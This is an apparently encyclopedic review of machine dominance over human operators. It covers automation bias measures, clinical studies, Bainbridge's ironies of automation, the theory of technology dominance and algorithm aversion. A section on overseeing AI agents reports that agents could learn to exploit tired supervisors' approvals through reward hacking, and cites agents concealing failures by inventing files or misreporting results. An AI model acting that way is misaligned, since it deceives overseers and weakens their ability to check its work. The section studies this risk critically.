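# Machine dominance over human operators: automation bias, skill loss and what design can do

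## What machine dominance means and how it is measured

Machine dominance is the influence that an automated system has on the decisions of a person who works with it, supervises it or can overrule it. This influence can help by correcting a person's wrong answer, or do harm by replacing a right answer with a wrong one. Researchers first studied it in fields such as aviation and healthcare, which have long relied on automated aids. It now also arises when software advises police officers, radiologists or programmers. Two concerns recur in the research. A machine may in practice make decisions that formally belong to a person, and a person who leaves enough decisions to a machine may lose the ability to make them. Not all researchers share these concerns. Some think people reject good advice from machines more often than they accept bad advice, and others think the outcome depends mostly on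 how designers divide the work between people and machines.

A lawsuit in Kentucky gives a simple example of the arrangement. In 2024 police arrested and jailed a man for check fraud after facial recognition software matched him to the suspect. Prosecutors later dropped the charges because he showed that he had not been at the bank when someone presented the check. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), the man accuses a detective in the city of Florence of relying on the match alone, although department policy treats a match only as a lead, not as proof of identity. In November 2026 a federal judge let the suit go ahead, ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The allegations remain unproven. Formally, the software only produced a candidate, and the detective,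 who was free to check the man's whereabouts, made the identification. But if the complaint is accurate, the match alone determined the outcome.

Researchers call the person in the detective's position the operator. The term comes from plants and cockpits, but it applies to anyone who works with an automated system and has the authority to overrule it. A detective who would otherwise have to find a suspect by comparing photographs and talking to witnesses instead starts with a name from the software and judges whether it is right. Autopilot changes the pilot's job even more, since the machine flies the plane and the pilot watches for the moment to step in. Both operators keep their formal authority but do less of the work that used to inform their decisions. Checking an answer properly takes much of the same evidence as producing one, and the operator now has less reason to gather it.

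### Bias, complacency and reliance

Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's output more weight than it deserves and to discount evidence against it. The psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues introduced the idea. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes their definition: people "use automated cues as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is doing the wrong thing because the machine advised it, as the detective allegedly did. An omission error is missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. *Deciding with the machine*, an article on clinical judgement in nursing, describes a novice who puts off reporting a patient's subtle deterioration because the system "did not flag anything". Omission errors are probably harder to trace afterwards, because there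 is no bad advice to point to.

Complacency is closely related to automation bias, and writers often conflate them. It means checking an automated system less than its real reliability warrants. Automation bias concerns how much weight an operator gives to the system's output, while complacency concerns whether the operator looks at anything else. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* lists the conditions in which clinicians are least likely to catch a machine's errors: the system has generally been reliable, they have several tasks on hand, and their shift is nearly over. The first condition is a problem for designers because a more reliable machine gives its operator less practice at catching errors and less reason to look for them.

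Operators also err by relying on machines too little. The nursing article also describes a ward nurse who receives the third sepsis alert of the night for patients she considers stable. After weeks of false alarms, she dismisses it by reflex. Over-reliance is accepting a machine's output when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. In a 1997 typology, the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called these opposite failures misuse and disuse. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) stresses that both terms refer to what people do, whereas trust is an attitude that can differ from behavior. An operator may follow a system he distrusts to save time or avoid blame. Asking people how much they trust a machine is therefore a weak measure of how much it influences their decisions.

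*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) summarises the theory of technology dominance, an older account from research on decision aids. The theory holds that people with little experience of a task are more likely to over-rely on automation.

### Why acceptance rates mislead

Counting how often people go along with a machine is an obvious but flawed way to measure its influence, as Spain's VioGén system shows. Police ask a woman who reports domestic violence a series of questions, and software turns her answers into a risk score from none to extreme. Officers may overrule the score, but officials say they accept it about 95% of the time, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. A judicial review of 98 killings of women the system had assessed found that 55 had been scored as negligible or low risk.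 The government announced a major overhaul of the programme in January 2025, according to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025).

A 95% acceptance rate can mean that officers defer to the software, or that they usually reach the same conclusions independently. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what officers would have concluded without seeing the software's score, which the acceptance rate does not show.

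The standard remedy is to ask the operator for an answer twice, once before seeing the machine's advice and once after. Psychologists call this the judge-advisor system. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of how people rely on AI advice and found that 20 used some version of this method. Ten of the 22 still scored reliance the traditional way, using only the advice and the final answer. That scoring counts people as over-reliant even if they were wrong before they saw the advice and the machine merely failed to correct them.

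### Counting harm and benefit separately

*AI Shall Have No Dominion* (Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues, 2023) bases its measure of dominance on the two-answer procedure. It defines dominance as the influence an AI system can exert on human judgement, and splits it into a negative part, automation bias, and a positive part, called algorithm appreciation. *Under what influence* (Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, 2026) extends the method and applies it to four medical studies.

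The method codes each case by whether the operator's first answer, the machine's advice and the final answer were each right. This gives eight possible patterns, which the table lists with counts from an invented set of 200 yes-or-no cases.

| First answer | Machine's advice | Final answer | Outcome | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Right answer lost | 20 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Right answer kept | 30 |
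| Wrong | Right | Right | Right answer gained | 45 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Correction missed | 15 |
| Right | Right | Right | Both right throughout | 80 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Both wrong throughout | 10 |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Right answer dropped despite the machine's support | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Error corrected without the machine's help | 0 |

Automation bias compares the top two rows. With N as the total number of cases, the formula is:

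automation bias = [lost ÷ (N − lost)] × [(N − kept) ÷ kept]

This is an odds ratio. The first bracket is the odds that a case ends with a right answer lost to bad advice. The second is the inverse of the odds that a case ends with a right answer kept in spite of bad advice. A value of 1 means that operators lost and kept equal numbers, a value above 1 means that they lost more than they kept, and 0 means that they lost none. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, write the formula out in the same way. (Campagner and colleagues remark at one point that the value is 1 when operators keep none of their right answers. By their own formula it would be infinite.)

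A matching measure, which Campagner and colleagues call self-anchoring bias, captures people's tendency to keep a wrong answer when the machine has offered the right one. It applies the same formula to the next two rows, with missed corrections in place of lost answers and gained answers in place of kept ones.

In the example, the operator is right in 130 of 200 cases (65%) before seeing the machine's advice and in 155 (77.5%) after seeing it. The machine is right in 140 (70%), so the two together do better than either alone. Most evaluators would look no further and call the system a success.

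The top two rows cover the 50 cases in which the operator had the right answer and the machine had the wrong one. These machine errors were therefore avoidable, but the operator adopted 20 of them, or 40%. Automation bias is (20 ÷ 180) × (170 ÷ 30), or 0.63. Self-anchoring is (15 ÷ 185) × (155 ÷ 45), or 0.28. An operator who always recognised which of the two answers was right would have scored 95%. The actual result fell 35 cases short of that, 20 because the operator accepted wrong advice and 15 because the operator rejected correct advice.

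So a rise in accuracy can hide a good deal of harmful dominance. The threshold of 1 is also generous. Campagner and colleagues treat a value near or below 1 as no significant sign of automation bias, so the operator in this example would pass despite giving up two in every five right answers. They prefer the odds ratio to simple proportions partly because it uses the whole sample, which tends to give narrower margins of error. But the additional cases don't show how people respond to bad advice, and when N is large the formula comes close to lost divided by kept. For most purposes, the plain proportion, 20 out of 50, is easier to interpret correctly.

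Some judgements are numbers, and then right and wrong are too coarse. For these the usual tool is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|

Suppose an engineer expects a repair to take 100 hours, the software predicts 140, and the engineer settles on 130. The engineer has moved 30 hours out of a possible 40, a weight of 0.75. The weight is 0 if the advice changed nothing and 1 if the person adopted it outright. The vertical bars make every difference positive, so a move away from the advice gets the same weight as an equal move towards it, and many researchers drop the bars for that reason. The ratio is undefined when the advice matches the first estimate. It also does not measure whether moving was wise, since the engineer's weight would still be 0.75 if the prediction of 140 hours were badly wrong.

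### What the measure shows among clinicians

Campagner and colleagues report 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions across their four studies, although the participants they list study by study total 314. In each study, the clinicians recorded a diagnosis, saw the machine's advice and then gave a final diagnosis. Twelve radiologists read 120 knee MRI scans, 21 medical professionals classified 20 heart tracings, seven orthopaedists looked for spinal fractures in 12 X-rays, and 274 endoscopy specialists and trainees judged up to 90 short video clips. The endoscopy study supplied most of the decisions, so the pooled figures mainly reflect its results.

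| Study | Machine's accuracy | Final agreement with machine | Answers changed | Automation bias | Self-anchoring bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 80% | 71% | 6% | 0.02 | 6.94 |
| Heart tracings | 70% | 79% | 10% | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Spinal X-rays | 78% | 72% | 24% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Endoscopy | 80% | 81% | 8% | 0.21 | 1.90 |
| All four | n/a | 79% | 8% | 0.19 | 2.00 |

Agreement between a clinician and a machine is not evidence that the clinician deferred, because two competent judges of the same case will usually agree. In the endoscopy study, clinicians agreed with the machine in 81% of cases, but they switched to its answer in only about 7%. In the other 74%, they had agreed with it before they saw its answer. In the MRI study, the radiologists were right 79% of the time unaided, and the machine was right 80% of the time. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 67%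 of yes-or-no questions without seeing each other's answers, and the observed agreement was 71%.

Excluding cases where clinicians already agreed with the advice, the main failure in these studies is under-reliance. The pooled automation bias of 0.19 means that clinicians abandoned roughly one in six of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. The pooled self-anchoring bias of 2.00 means that they failed to accept about two in three corrections when their own answers were wrong and the advice was right. The radiologists hardly changed their answers at all, and missed far more corrections than they accepted.

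Groups behaved quite differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Novices reading heart tracings with advice but no explanation changed a quarter of their answers, while experts given the same advice changed 6%. The novices' automation bias was 0.62, with a margin of error from 0.26 to 1.48, so the data cannot rule out a serious problem. They also gained the most from the advice, which about doubled their odds of a right answer. Harmful and beneficial influence rose together, which is a good reason to count them separately. Orthopaedists with low confidence in their own answers changed slightly more of them for the worse than for the better, but with only seven participants in total, this is a hint at most.

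Most of the machines behind these numbers were simulations, the clinicians answered online questionnaires with no patient waiting, and the analysis does not correct for the large number of comparisons it makes. To measure influence, the researchers also had every clinician commit to a diagnosis before seeing the advice, which may itself make people think harder and defend what they have written. Software in a clinic often shows its answer straight away, and its influence there could well be stronger than the influence measured this way.

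A Swedish study using the same formula found a less reassuring result. In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues (2025) asked 259 primary care physicians and medical students to diagnose 21 images of children's eardrums. The participants first worked alone, then saw the images again in a new order with invented AI probabilities that favoured the correct diagnosis for 18 images and a wrong one for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but on the three images with wrong advice it fell from 41% to 25%. On those three images, participants abandoned 174 of their initially correct answers and kept 148, which gives an automation bias of 1.2. Among physicians with at least eleven years of clinical work, the value was 0.9.

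The machine may not have caused all of that loss. The result rests on three hard images that people felt unsure about from the start, and some answers would have changed between the two rounds anyway. In 44 of the 455 cases where both the participant and the machine had been wrong, the participant reached the right diagnosis in the second round without correct advice. Changes on that scale are far too small to explain the loss of more than half the right answers, but a control group that saw the images twice without advice would have shown how much to subtract. The published counts also imply a final accuracy of about 70%, while the text reports 75%, although the counts for the three misleading images match the rest of the paper.

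The Swedish participants may have given way more readily than the Italian radiologists partly because the study designs differed. Campagner and colleagues' clinicians revised each answer moments after giving it, whereas Hedman and colleagues' participants saw the images again in shuffled order, for 30 seconds each, and had no recent answer to defend. The groups also differed in expertise, since the Italian group were certified radiologists reading scans in their own specialty and the Swedish group included 78 medical students.

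The eight patterns do not capture one kind of influence. When the operator and the machine make the same mistake from the start, the operator's final answer does not change, so the machine appears to have had no effect. But the machine's agreement may stop a doctor from ordering the test that would have exposed the mistake. Campagner and colleagues try to detect this influence by also recording the operator's confidence before and after the advice. They consider it a good sign if confidence falls when both are wrong and rises when both are right.

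### Where no answer is correct

All of this depends on someone knowing the right answer. Someone does for a knee scan from an archive, but the answer is less clear for VioGén, because a high score brings police protection. If no attack follows, the record will look the same whether the score was too high or the protection worked.

Other questions have no right answer. A manager might ask a chatbot which of two capable candidates to hire, how to word a difficult letter, or whether to put loyalty to a colleague above candour towards a client. The manager's own inclination is neither right nor wrong, so the first column of the table can't be filled in, and without it nobody can compute lost answers, kept answers or their ratio. Raees and Papangelis point out that researchers have developed these measures mostly on classification tasks, where the user accepts or rejects a single output. The output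 of generative AI often has no fixed correct version, and some parts of it can be good while others are bad. An operator may adopt both a draft's sound structure and its one false claim, and no single row of the table describes that.

Researchers can still measure deference, which means adopting the machine's option whether or not a correct answer exists. They can record how often people abandon their own option for the machine's. When the judgement is a number, they can compute the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the machine's. Experiments can detect deference by giving different people opposite advice on the same question. A high rate shows that the machine's advice changes people's choices. Whether people defer too much depends on whether they had good grounds to follow the advice, which can't be determined by counting right and wrong answers.

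## The view that automation takes over judgement and wears away skill

Researchers who measure automation bias and similar effects score one decision at a time and treat the operator's ability as fixed. Some researchers think automation may erode this ability, because a machine that does most of a job also removes the practice through which people learned to do it. On this view, the longer operators work with the machine, the less able they become to judge it or take over from it.

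### Bainbridge's ironies

The classic statement of this view is Bainbridge's five-page paper *Ironies of Automation* (1983). It deals mainly with process plants such as power stations, where computers had taken over adjustments that operators used to make by hand. Operators' errors had contributed to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and managers, designers and regulators called for systems without operators, as the retired US accident investigator Barry Strauch recounts in his own *Ironies of Automation* (2017).

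Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, thought that replacing operators with automation would not eliminate human error, because designers make mistakes too, and those mistakes stay in the system. Designers who consider the operator unreliable still automate only what they know how to automate. They leave the operator with "an arbitrary collection of tasks" that they may have done little to support. These tasks are mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

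Taking over requires manual skill. When experienced operators move a process to a new setting, they make few adjustments and the output settles smoothly at the new level. Beginners overshoot and then overcorrect, so the output swings around the target. Judging how much to adjust and when is the part of the skill that suffers most from lack of practice, so someone who has spent years watching the plant may handle it like a beginner. If the output starts to swing, he can't easily tell whether the plant is faulty or he has misjudged his last move, and each correction adds to his workload. This happens when something has already gone wrong and he needs more skill and a lighter workload than usual.

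Diagnosing the fault takes long-term knowledge of how the plant behaves. People build this knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute, and they retrieve it easily only if they use it often. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand. Those operators risked skill loss, the decline of an ability they once had, and their successors might never acquire it. If the concern was justified, a plant could run well for decades before anyone noticed that its operators lacked these skills.

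Operators also need a current picture of the plant, which Bainbridge called working storage. It includes the conclusions they have drawn from the readings, what they expect next and what they plan to do. Later researchers use the term situation awareness for much the same thing, which is knowing what a system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. The picture takes time to build, so operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over from a computer in a hurry doesn't have that time and has to act on very little information.

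Bainbridge considered it close to impossible for a person to keep effective watch over an automatic system. Laboratory studies had found that even highly motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it. An alarm system can monitor instead, but then someone has to notice when it fails. Managers can make operators write down the readings, but people can copy numbers without taking them in. The automatic system may even hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is beyond anyone's control.

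Even an operator who stayed alert would have what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The company installed the computer because it makes these decisions faster and better than a person, using more information, so the operator cannot check its working as it goes along and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was too poor to make the decision, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to approve it.

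She also thought people would resent such work, which is boring and carries heavy responsibility. At one plant she knew of, managers had to stay through the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. Her "final irony" was that the most successful automatic systems may need the most spending on training, because they so rarely need a person to step in that their operators get little practice on the job.

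Bainbridge argued from psychological principles and other people's studies, and ran no experiment of her own. Some of the studies she cited favoured automation. In one, people controlled a single process better by hand but did better with an autopilot in a busy cockpit simulator. She took this to mean that machines help most when the workload is heavy. She also thought that the response to a failure had to be automatic if the failure would unfold within seconds. If engineers could not make that response reliable and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the plant.

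### The theory of technology dominance

Bainbridge's operators mostly supervised machines, but auditors, tax advisers and doctors more often consult one and then decide for themselves. In 1998 the accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton made a related argument about these professionals, which they called the theory of technology dominance. They wanted to explain why expert systems, programs that store specialists' knowledge for others to use, had failed commercially. The big professional firms had promoted these systems in the 1980s as a way to cut labour costs and share expertise, but a decade later had all but given up on them. *An Extension of the Theory of Technology Dominance* (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2022) recounts these origins and extends the theory. It was later published in a peer-reviewed version (Sutton, Arnold and Holt, 2023).

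TheorizeIt's *Theory of Technology Dominance* (2011), an entry in an online reference work, defines dominance as the state in which a decision aid takes primary control of a decision from its user. This can only happen to someone who relies on the aid, so the first phase of the theory covers what makes people rely on it. The second phase covers how the aid affects their decisions, and the third covers how long use affects their skills and their profession. Arnold and Sutton state the theory in eight propositions.

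| | Prediction in plain words | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Among people with low to moderate experience, the less experienced rely on the aid more | Experiments support it; one company's records point the other way |
| 2 | People rely on an aid more when the task is more complex | Experiments support it |
| 3 | Experienced people with a complex task rely more on an aid they know well | No clear support |
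| 4 | Experienced people with a complex task rely more on an aid that works through the problem as they would | Experiments support it; one company's records show no effect |
| 5 | When the user and the aid differ in expertise, the less expert the user, the greater the risk of a bad decision | Several experiments support it |
| 6 | When the user and the aid are equally expert, relying on the aid improves decisions | Early support, more doubtful recently |
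| 7 | Continued use of an aid erodes the user's skill in that field | A few studies, mostly of auditors and accountants, support it |
| 8 | Wide, long-term use of an aid slows the growth of knowledge in the field | Hardly tested |

The first four propositions predict when novices and experts will rely on an aid. Novices rely on it because they have no method of their own to compare with its advice and gain nothing by rejecting it. Experts have their own method and will rely on an aid only if it saves them effort. This requires the task to be hard, and the aid to be familiar and work in a way that makes sense to them.

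In the second phase, a novice using an expert system may make mistakes in gathering and interpreting the information it needs. The novice also doesn't know enough to question the system's answer. A trainee auditor might misread a client's records, enter the wrong figure and accept a conclusion that a senior colleague would have found odd. Experts can catch such errors. Arnold and Sutton wanted the aid to act as an "electronic colleague" that exchanges suggestions with the expert, as two specialists do when discussing a case.

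The fifth proposition compares novices with more expert users, and does not predict that novices would do better without the aid. Novices can gain more than they lose from it, as they did when reading electrocardiograms in Campagner and colleagues' data. A firm could reasonably give its trainees such a system to improve their current decisions. The theory's stronger objection concerns what the trainees will know in ten years, which is part of the theory's third phase.

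### How the propositions have fared

Few researchers have tested the theory as a whole. Only Hampton's experiment, published in 2005, covered all four propositions about reliance together, and according to Sutton and colleagues it supported all but the one on familiarity. The participants all rated their familiarity with the aid as high, so Hampton could not compare them with less familiar users.

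Goddard and colleagues tested at least three of the four in 2014, with a similar result. They gave clinicians 20 invented prescribing cases and asked for an answer before showing them simulated advice, as Patient Safety Solutions describes in *ISMP's Grissinger on Overreliance on Technology* (2019). The clinicians gave up a right answer in 5.2% of all cases, and the more experienced ones did so less often. This figure understates the effect of bad advice because it is a share of all cases, not just those where the advice was wrong.

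Another experiment casts doubt on the idea that experts weigh up how an aid works. In *Technology Dominance in Complex Decision Making*, Jensen, Lowry and colleagues (2010) studied an aid for detecting lies, with students as the novices and police officers as the experts. The students relied on it much more than the officers did, as the theory predicts. The officers relied on it to some degree, but there was no sign that they looked up the information explaining how it reached its conclusions.

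The evidence from real work is harder to interpret. Sutton and colleagues write that a doctoral dissertation, Williams (2020), *The Role of Complexity within Intelligent Decision Aids on User Reliance*, used more than 100,000 credit-risk assessments and strongly supports every part of the reliance model. The dissertation's results are much less favourable. Williams analysed 4,940 ratings that a company's staff had made with a decision aid. More experienced staff relied on the aid more, which he calls "inconsistent with the propositions". Familiarity and fit with the user's way of thinking made no measurable difference to reliance.

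Williams measured the complexity of the model inside the aid, not the complexity of each task. Sutton and colleagues suggest that model complexity could stand in for task complexity. If so, his findings also count against the second proposition, because staff relied slightly less on the more complex models.

His data do not refute the theory either. He left out 10,904 cases in which staff bypassed the models and used their own judgement, although he grants that these could count as rejections of the aid. If experienced staff did most of the bypassing, including those cases might reverse the result.

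Experiments on decision quality have supported the theory more. In *Impact of intelligent decision aids on expert and novice decision‐makers’ judgments*, Arnold, Collier and colleagues (2004) studied a system for advising on insolvent companies. Novices who used it overreacted and became more biased, whereas experts used it to moderate their usual biases. Later results for experts have been less clear, which Sutton and colleagues blame on systems that don't really collaborate with their users. They may be right, but this defence makes the sixth proposition difficult to disprove, since anyone can blame a bad result on the wrong kind of system.

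The eighth proposition is the most ambitious and the least tested. Professions add to their knowledge when practitioners approach problems differently and argue about the results. If everyone learns from the same system, there may be less to argue about, and a system that stores existing expertise will not replace the ideas that get lost. It is hard to know when a field has stagnated, or what it would otherwise have discovered. Sutton and colleagues now propose that building intelligent systems may also produce new knowledge, and mention medical AI that searches research findings for new relationships. Their theory now allows for both decline and progress, but does not specify when to expect each.

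### Shallow learning and skill lay-offs

The 1998 theory predicted that novices would learn too little from expert systems, but barely explained why. Sutton and colleagues try to give a better explanation. They describe expertise as a store of patterns. Experts see how the facts of a case relate to one another and recall what worked when they last met the same arrangement. Beginners tend to remember surface details, which may be different next time. A system that leads them through fixed steps lets them finish the work without learning how its parts connect. Completing the steps also takes effort that they could otherwise put into the decision. Firms make this worse by dividing a task among so many people and programs that nobody learns the whole task.

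Research on memory in groups provides another part of the explanation. People who work together remember who knows what, and each contributes knowledge the others lack. With a search engine, the exchange goes only one way. People remember where to find a fact instead of the fact itself, and then overestimate how much they know. Sutton and colleagues expect professionals to treat advisory systems the same way.

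Sutton and colleagues' evidence on overconfidence is mixed. Junior auditors at one large firm believed they were better than their predecessors because the software made their tasks so easy. In another study, junior auditors admitted that they didn't really know what they were doing when they ran the automated steps. Sutton and colleagues cite both as signs of lost learning, and both may be, but only the first group overrated itself. They also acknowledge that the underlying research concerns warning systems and internet searches, and that researchers still have to test whether it applies to systems that advise professionals.

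For experts, the danger is what Sutton and colleagues call a skill lay-off, a long period in which they do not use a skill because the system does the work. Some designers let experts choose when to leave a decision to the machine. Sutton and colleagues predict that this will work well at first, but that experts will step back more often and for longer as they come to trust the system and other work piles up. Eventually, they predict, the experts will know little more than novices and make the same mistakes.

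This prediction undermines the theory's claim that experts benefit from an expert system. They are supposed to benefit because they can question the system, but if it lets them stop doing so, they gradually lose that ability. Sutton and colleagues expect the risk to be greater when the system cannot explain its reasoning, because the expert then learns nothing from the cases the system handles.

### Overseeing AI agents

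AI agents are programs that carry out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. They turn ordinary users into supervisors, often of work those users have never done by hand. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "Oversight degrades the overseer," meaning that supervising agents makes people worse at supervising them.

An agent's user has to get a task done while making sure the agent does no damage. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its actions faster than anyone can properly read them, and keeps asking for permission to continue. After enough requests, users stop paying attention to what they are approving, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Users who hand over most of the work also get less practice at weighing evidence and solving problems, so their skills fade, and beginners may never develop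 them. Rest can relieve fatigue but can't restore a supervisor's lost understanding of the work, so the two problems call for different responses.

Mitchell and colleagues then describe a feedback loop through which supervision by tired people could change the agents themselves. Suppose an agent presents a plan for tidying up a database. An alert programmer would ask why it wants to delete a particular table, but a tired one sees a fluent explanation and clicks "approve". If the developer uses that approval as a sign of success in training, the agent learns to produce more of the confident, simplified, easily skimmed plans that tired people approve. People check such plans even less, so the next round of approvals is even weaker evidence that the work was good.

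This can happen without any developer intending it. Developers want correct work that someone has checked, but training that rewards approval, which is easy to count, can teach an agent to exploit a person's weakened attention, a problem known as reward hacking. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that agents could learn which failures their supervisors tend to miss. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by inventing files or giving unsupported results.

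The paper argues a position and contains no experiment, and the evidence it cites is stronger for some steps of its argument than for others. Direct evidence shows that people who supervise coding agents take shortcuts. In a study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. Other research found that people prefer AI models that flatter them, which makes it plausible that approval rewards the wrong qualities.

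The evidence of lasting decline is less direct. One study found weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. But writing an essay is a different task from supervising an agent, and brain connectivity does not measure how well someone spots mistakes. Much of the other evidence comes from older forms of automation or from users' own accounts. It suggests that people may lose skills when a machine does their work, but does not show that supervising the machine causes any additional loss.

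The complete loop is an inference. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and do not identify an agent that has gone through it. To confirm it, researchers would have to find that careless approvals enter training, that the resulting agents produce plans that are easier to approve without scrutiny, and that people then check those plans less. Mitchell and colleagues also note that developers increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models. They take this as another reason not to count on human feedback to correct errors, but it also means a tired person's approval may affect training less than the loop requires.

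They also consider the objection that people will adapt. On this argument, users will learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines and autocomplete. The objection holds that the present effects are real but modest, and that designers who treat them as permanent will be designing for a temporary problem.

Their best reply is that the tasks differ. A search engine returns a page for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks for authority to act, and the user has to follow a plan of many steps as the agent carries it out. They also point to the growing number of people who report trouble staying attentive, and to the essay study. But these findings describe how people cope now, and can't show whether they will cope better after years of practice.

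Finally, they argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to adjust, and that progress can make supervision harder. In one study, attempts to improve models' reasoning also made the models more likely to invent tools or misreport what a tool had done. Later models may not share that fault, so the study is weak evidence for a general rule. The comparison with search engines may support Mitchell and colleagues' argument more strongly than they claim. If Sutton and colleagues are right, people did adapt to search engines, but partly by remembering less and overestimating what they knew.

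## The view that people under-use machines, or are right to follow them

Bainbridge and the researchers who followed her worry mainly that operators will come to depend on machines too much. Others doubt that this is the main problem, for two independent reasons. First, people often refuse help from a machine that would have made them more accurate. Second, if a machine is better than its operator, following it may be the sensible choice even though it will sometimes be wrong.

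### Algorithm aversion

Simple statistical formulas outperformed expert judgement long before modern AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 forecasting studies, on subjects such as grades and parole violations, and found that formulas did better than people. In a later analysis of 136 studies of health and behaviour, their average advantage was 10%. Yet people often preferred a human forecaster. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this reluctance and ran five experiments on when it arises.

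In the first, 361 people played business school admissions officers, reading the application details of real past students and predicting how well each had done compared with classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same information. One group practised on 15 students and saw their own predictions, the model's and the true results. A second group saw only how well they had done, a third saw only how well the model had done, and the rest skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid a bonus based on their own predictions or the model's for ten more students. The bonus was a dollar for each prediction within five percentiles of the truth.

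The model outperformed the human forecasters in all five experiments. But people who had seen its results trusted it less and chose it less often than people who had not, even when they had just watched it do better than a person. Dietvorst and colleagues think that people lose confidence in a machine faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. For example, a driver who picks a slow detour thinks little of it, but may stop using a navigation system that picks the same one. The effect also appeared when people chose between the model and a stranger's predictions, so pride in their own judgement can't fully explain it.

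This is a problem for designers because operators need to see a machine's errors to learn when to doubt it, but seeing them may put operators off the machine altogether. The experiments exaggerated the problem in one respect, because participants had to accept or reject the model for all ten predictions at once, whereas most operators can decide case by case. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. They may have been resisting partly because they lost control.

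### How often people reject good advice

Rejecting a machine's judgement can have terrible results. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgement.

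It is harder to establish whether people reject good advice more often than they accept bad advice. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, cite a systematic review as finding that under-reliance is the more common failure. The work they cite, *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025), proposes a way to measure what people and AI add to each other and reports two experiments. It is not a systematic review and does not contain that finding.

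Gor and colleagues' own data lean towards under-reliance. They ran a quiz tournament in which 23 experienced players, working in teams, agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI systems and then settled on a final one. The teams were right 43% of the time before seeing the AI answers and 82% afterwards. They missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt a correct AI answer, and switched from a correct answer to a wrong one in 1.7% of the cases where they had started out right. Both rates are low, perhaps because the players were motivated experts who had discussed each question before seeing any advice. Among the clinicians in the earlier studies, under-reliance was the larger problem in Campagner and colleagues' data, while Hedman and colleagues' participants gave up more right answers than they kept when the advice was bad. The balance seems to depend on the setting, and there is no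 good basis for a general ratio of under-reliance to over-reliance.

Some people also trust AI more than they should. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or AI-made. They also gave participants guidance that was right only half the time, no better than chance. Participants with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from AI-made ones if they believed the guidance came from AI. Trust in humans made no difference among those who believed it came from people. The participants who favoured AI may have differed from the others in other ways that explain the result, but it is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to machines.

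### Who follows the machine, and about whom

How people treat a machine may depend on how much they know about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested this on 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy's. They then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The instructions attributed the recommendation to either an AI or a human analyst, and described the adviser as either having completed extensive testing and training or still undergoing it. The recommendations were correct or incorrect at random.

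Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, using quiz questions, experience with programming and AI applications, and how much they had heard about AI. They expected people who knew nothing to be wary, people who knew a little to be overconfident, and people who knew a lot to be more discerning. The results roughly matched this. People with the least background had a 20% chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25% for people with more background and 16% for those with the most.

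Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a shift from aversion to automation bias and then to better judgement, but the switching rate counts both good and bad changes. In the practice rounds, participants averaged 2.65 right answers out of five, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to listen to an adviser they believed was well tested. The drop at the end is also based on few people, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether participants favoured the human or the AI depended on how well tested the adviser was. They switched most often for a well-tested human analyst, but when the adviser was still in testing, they switched more often for the AI.

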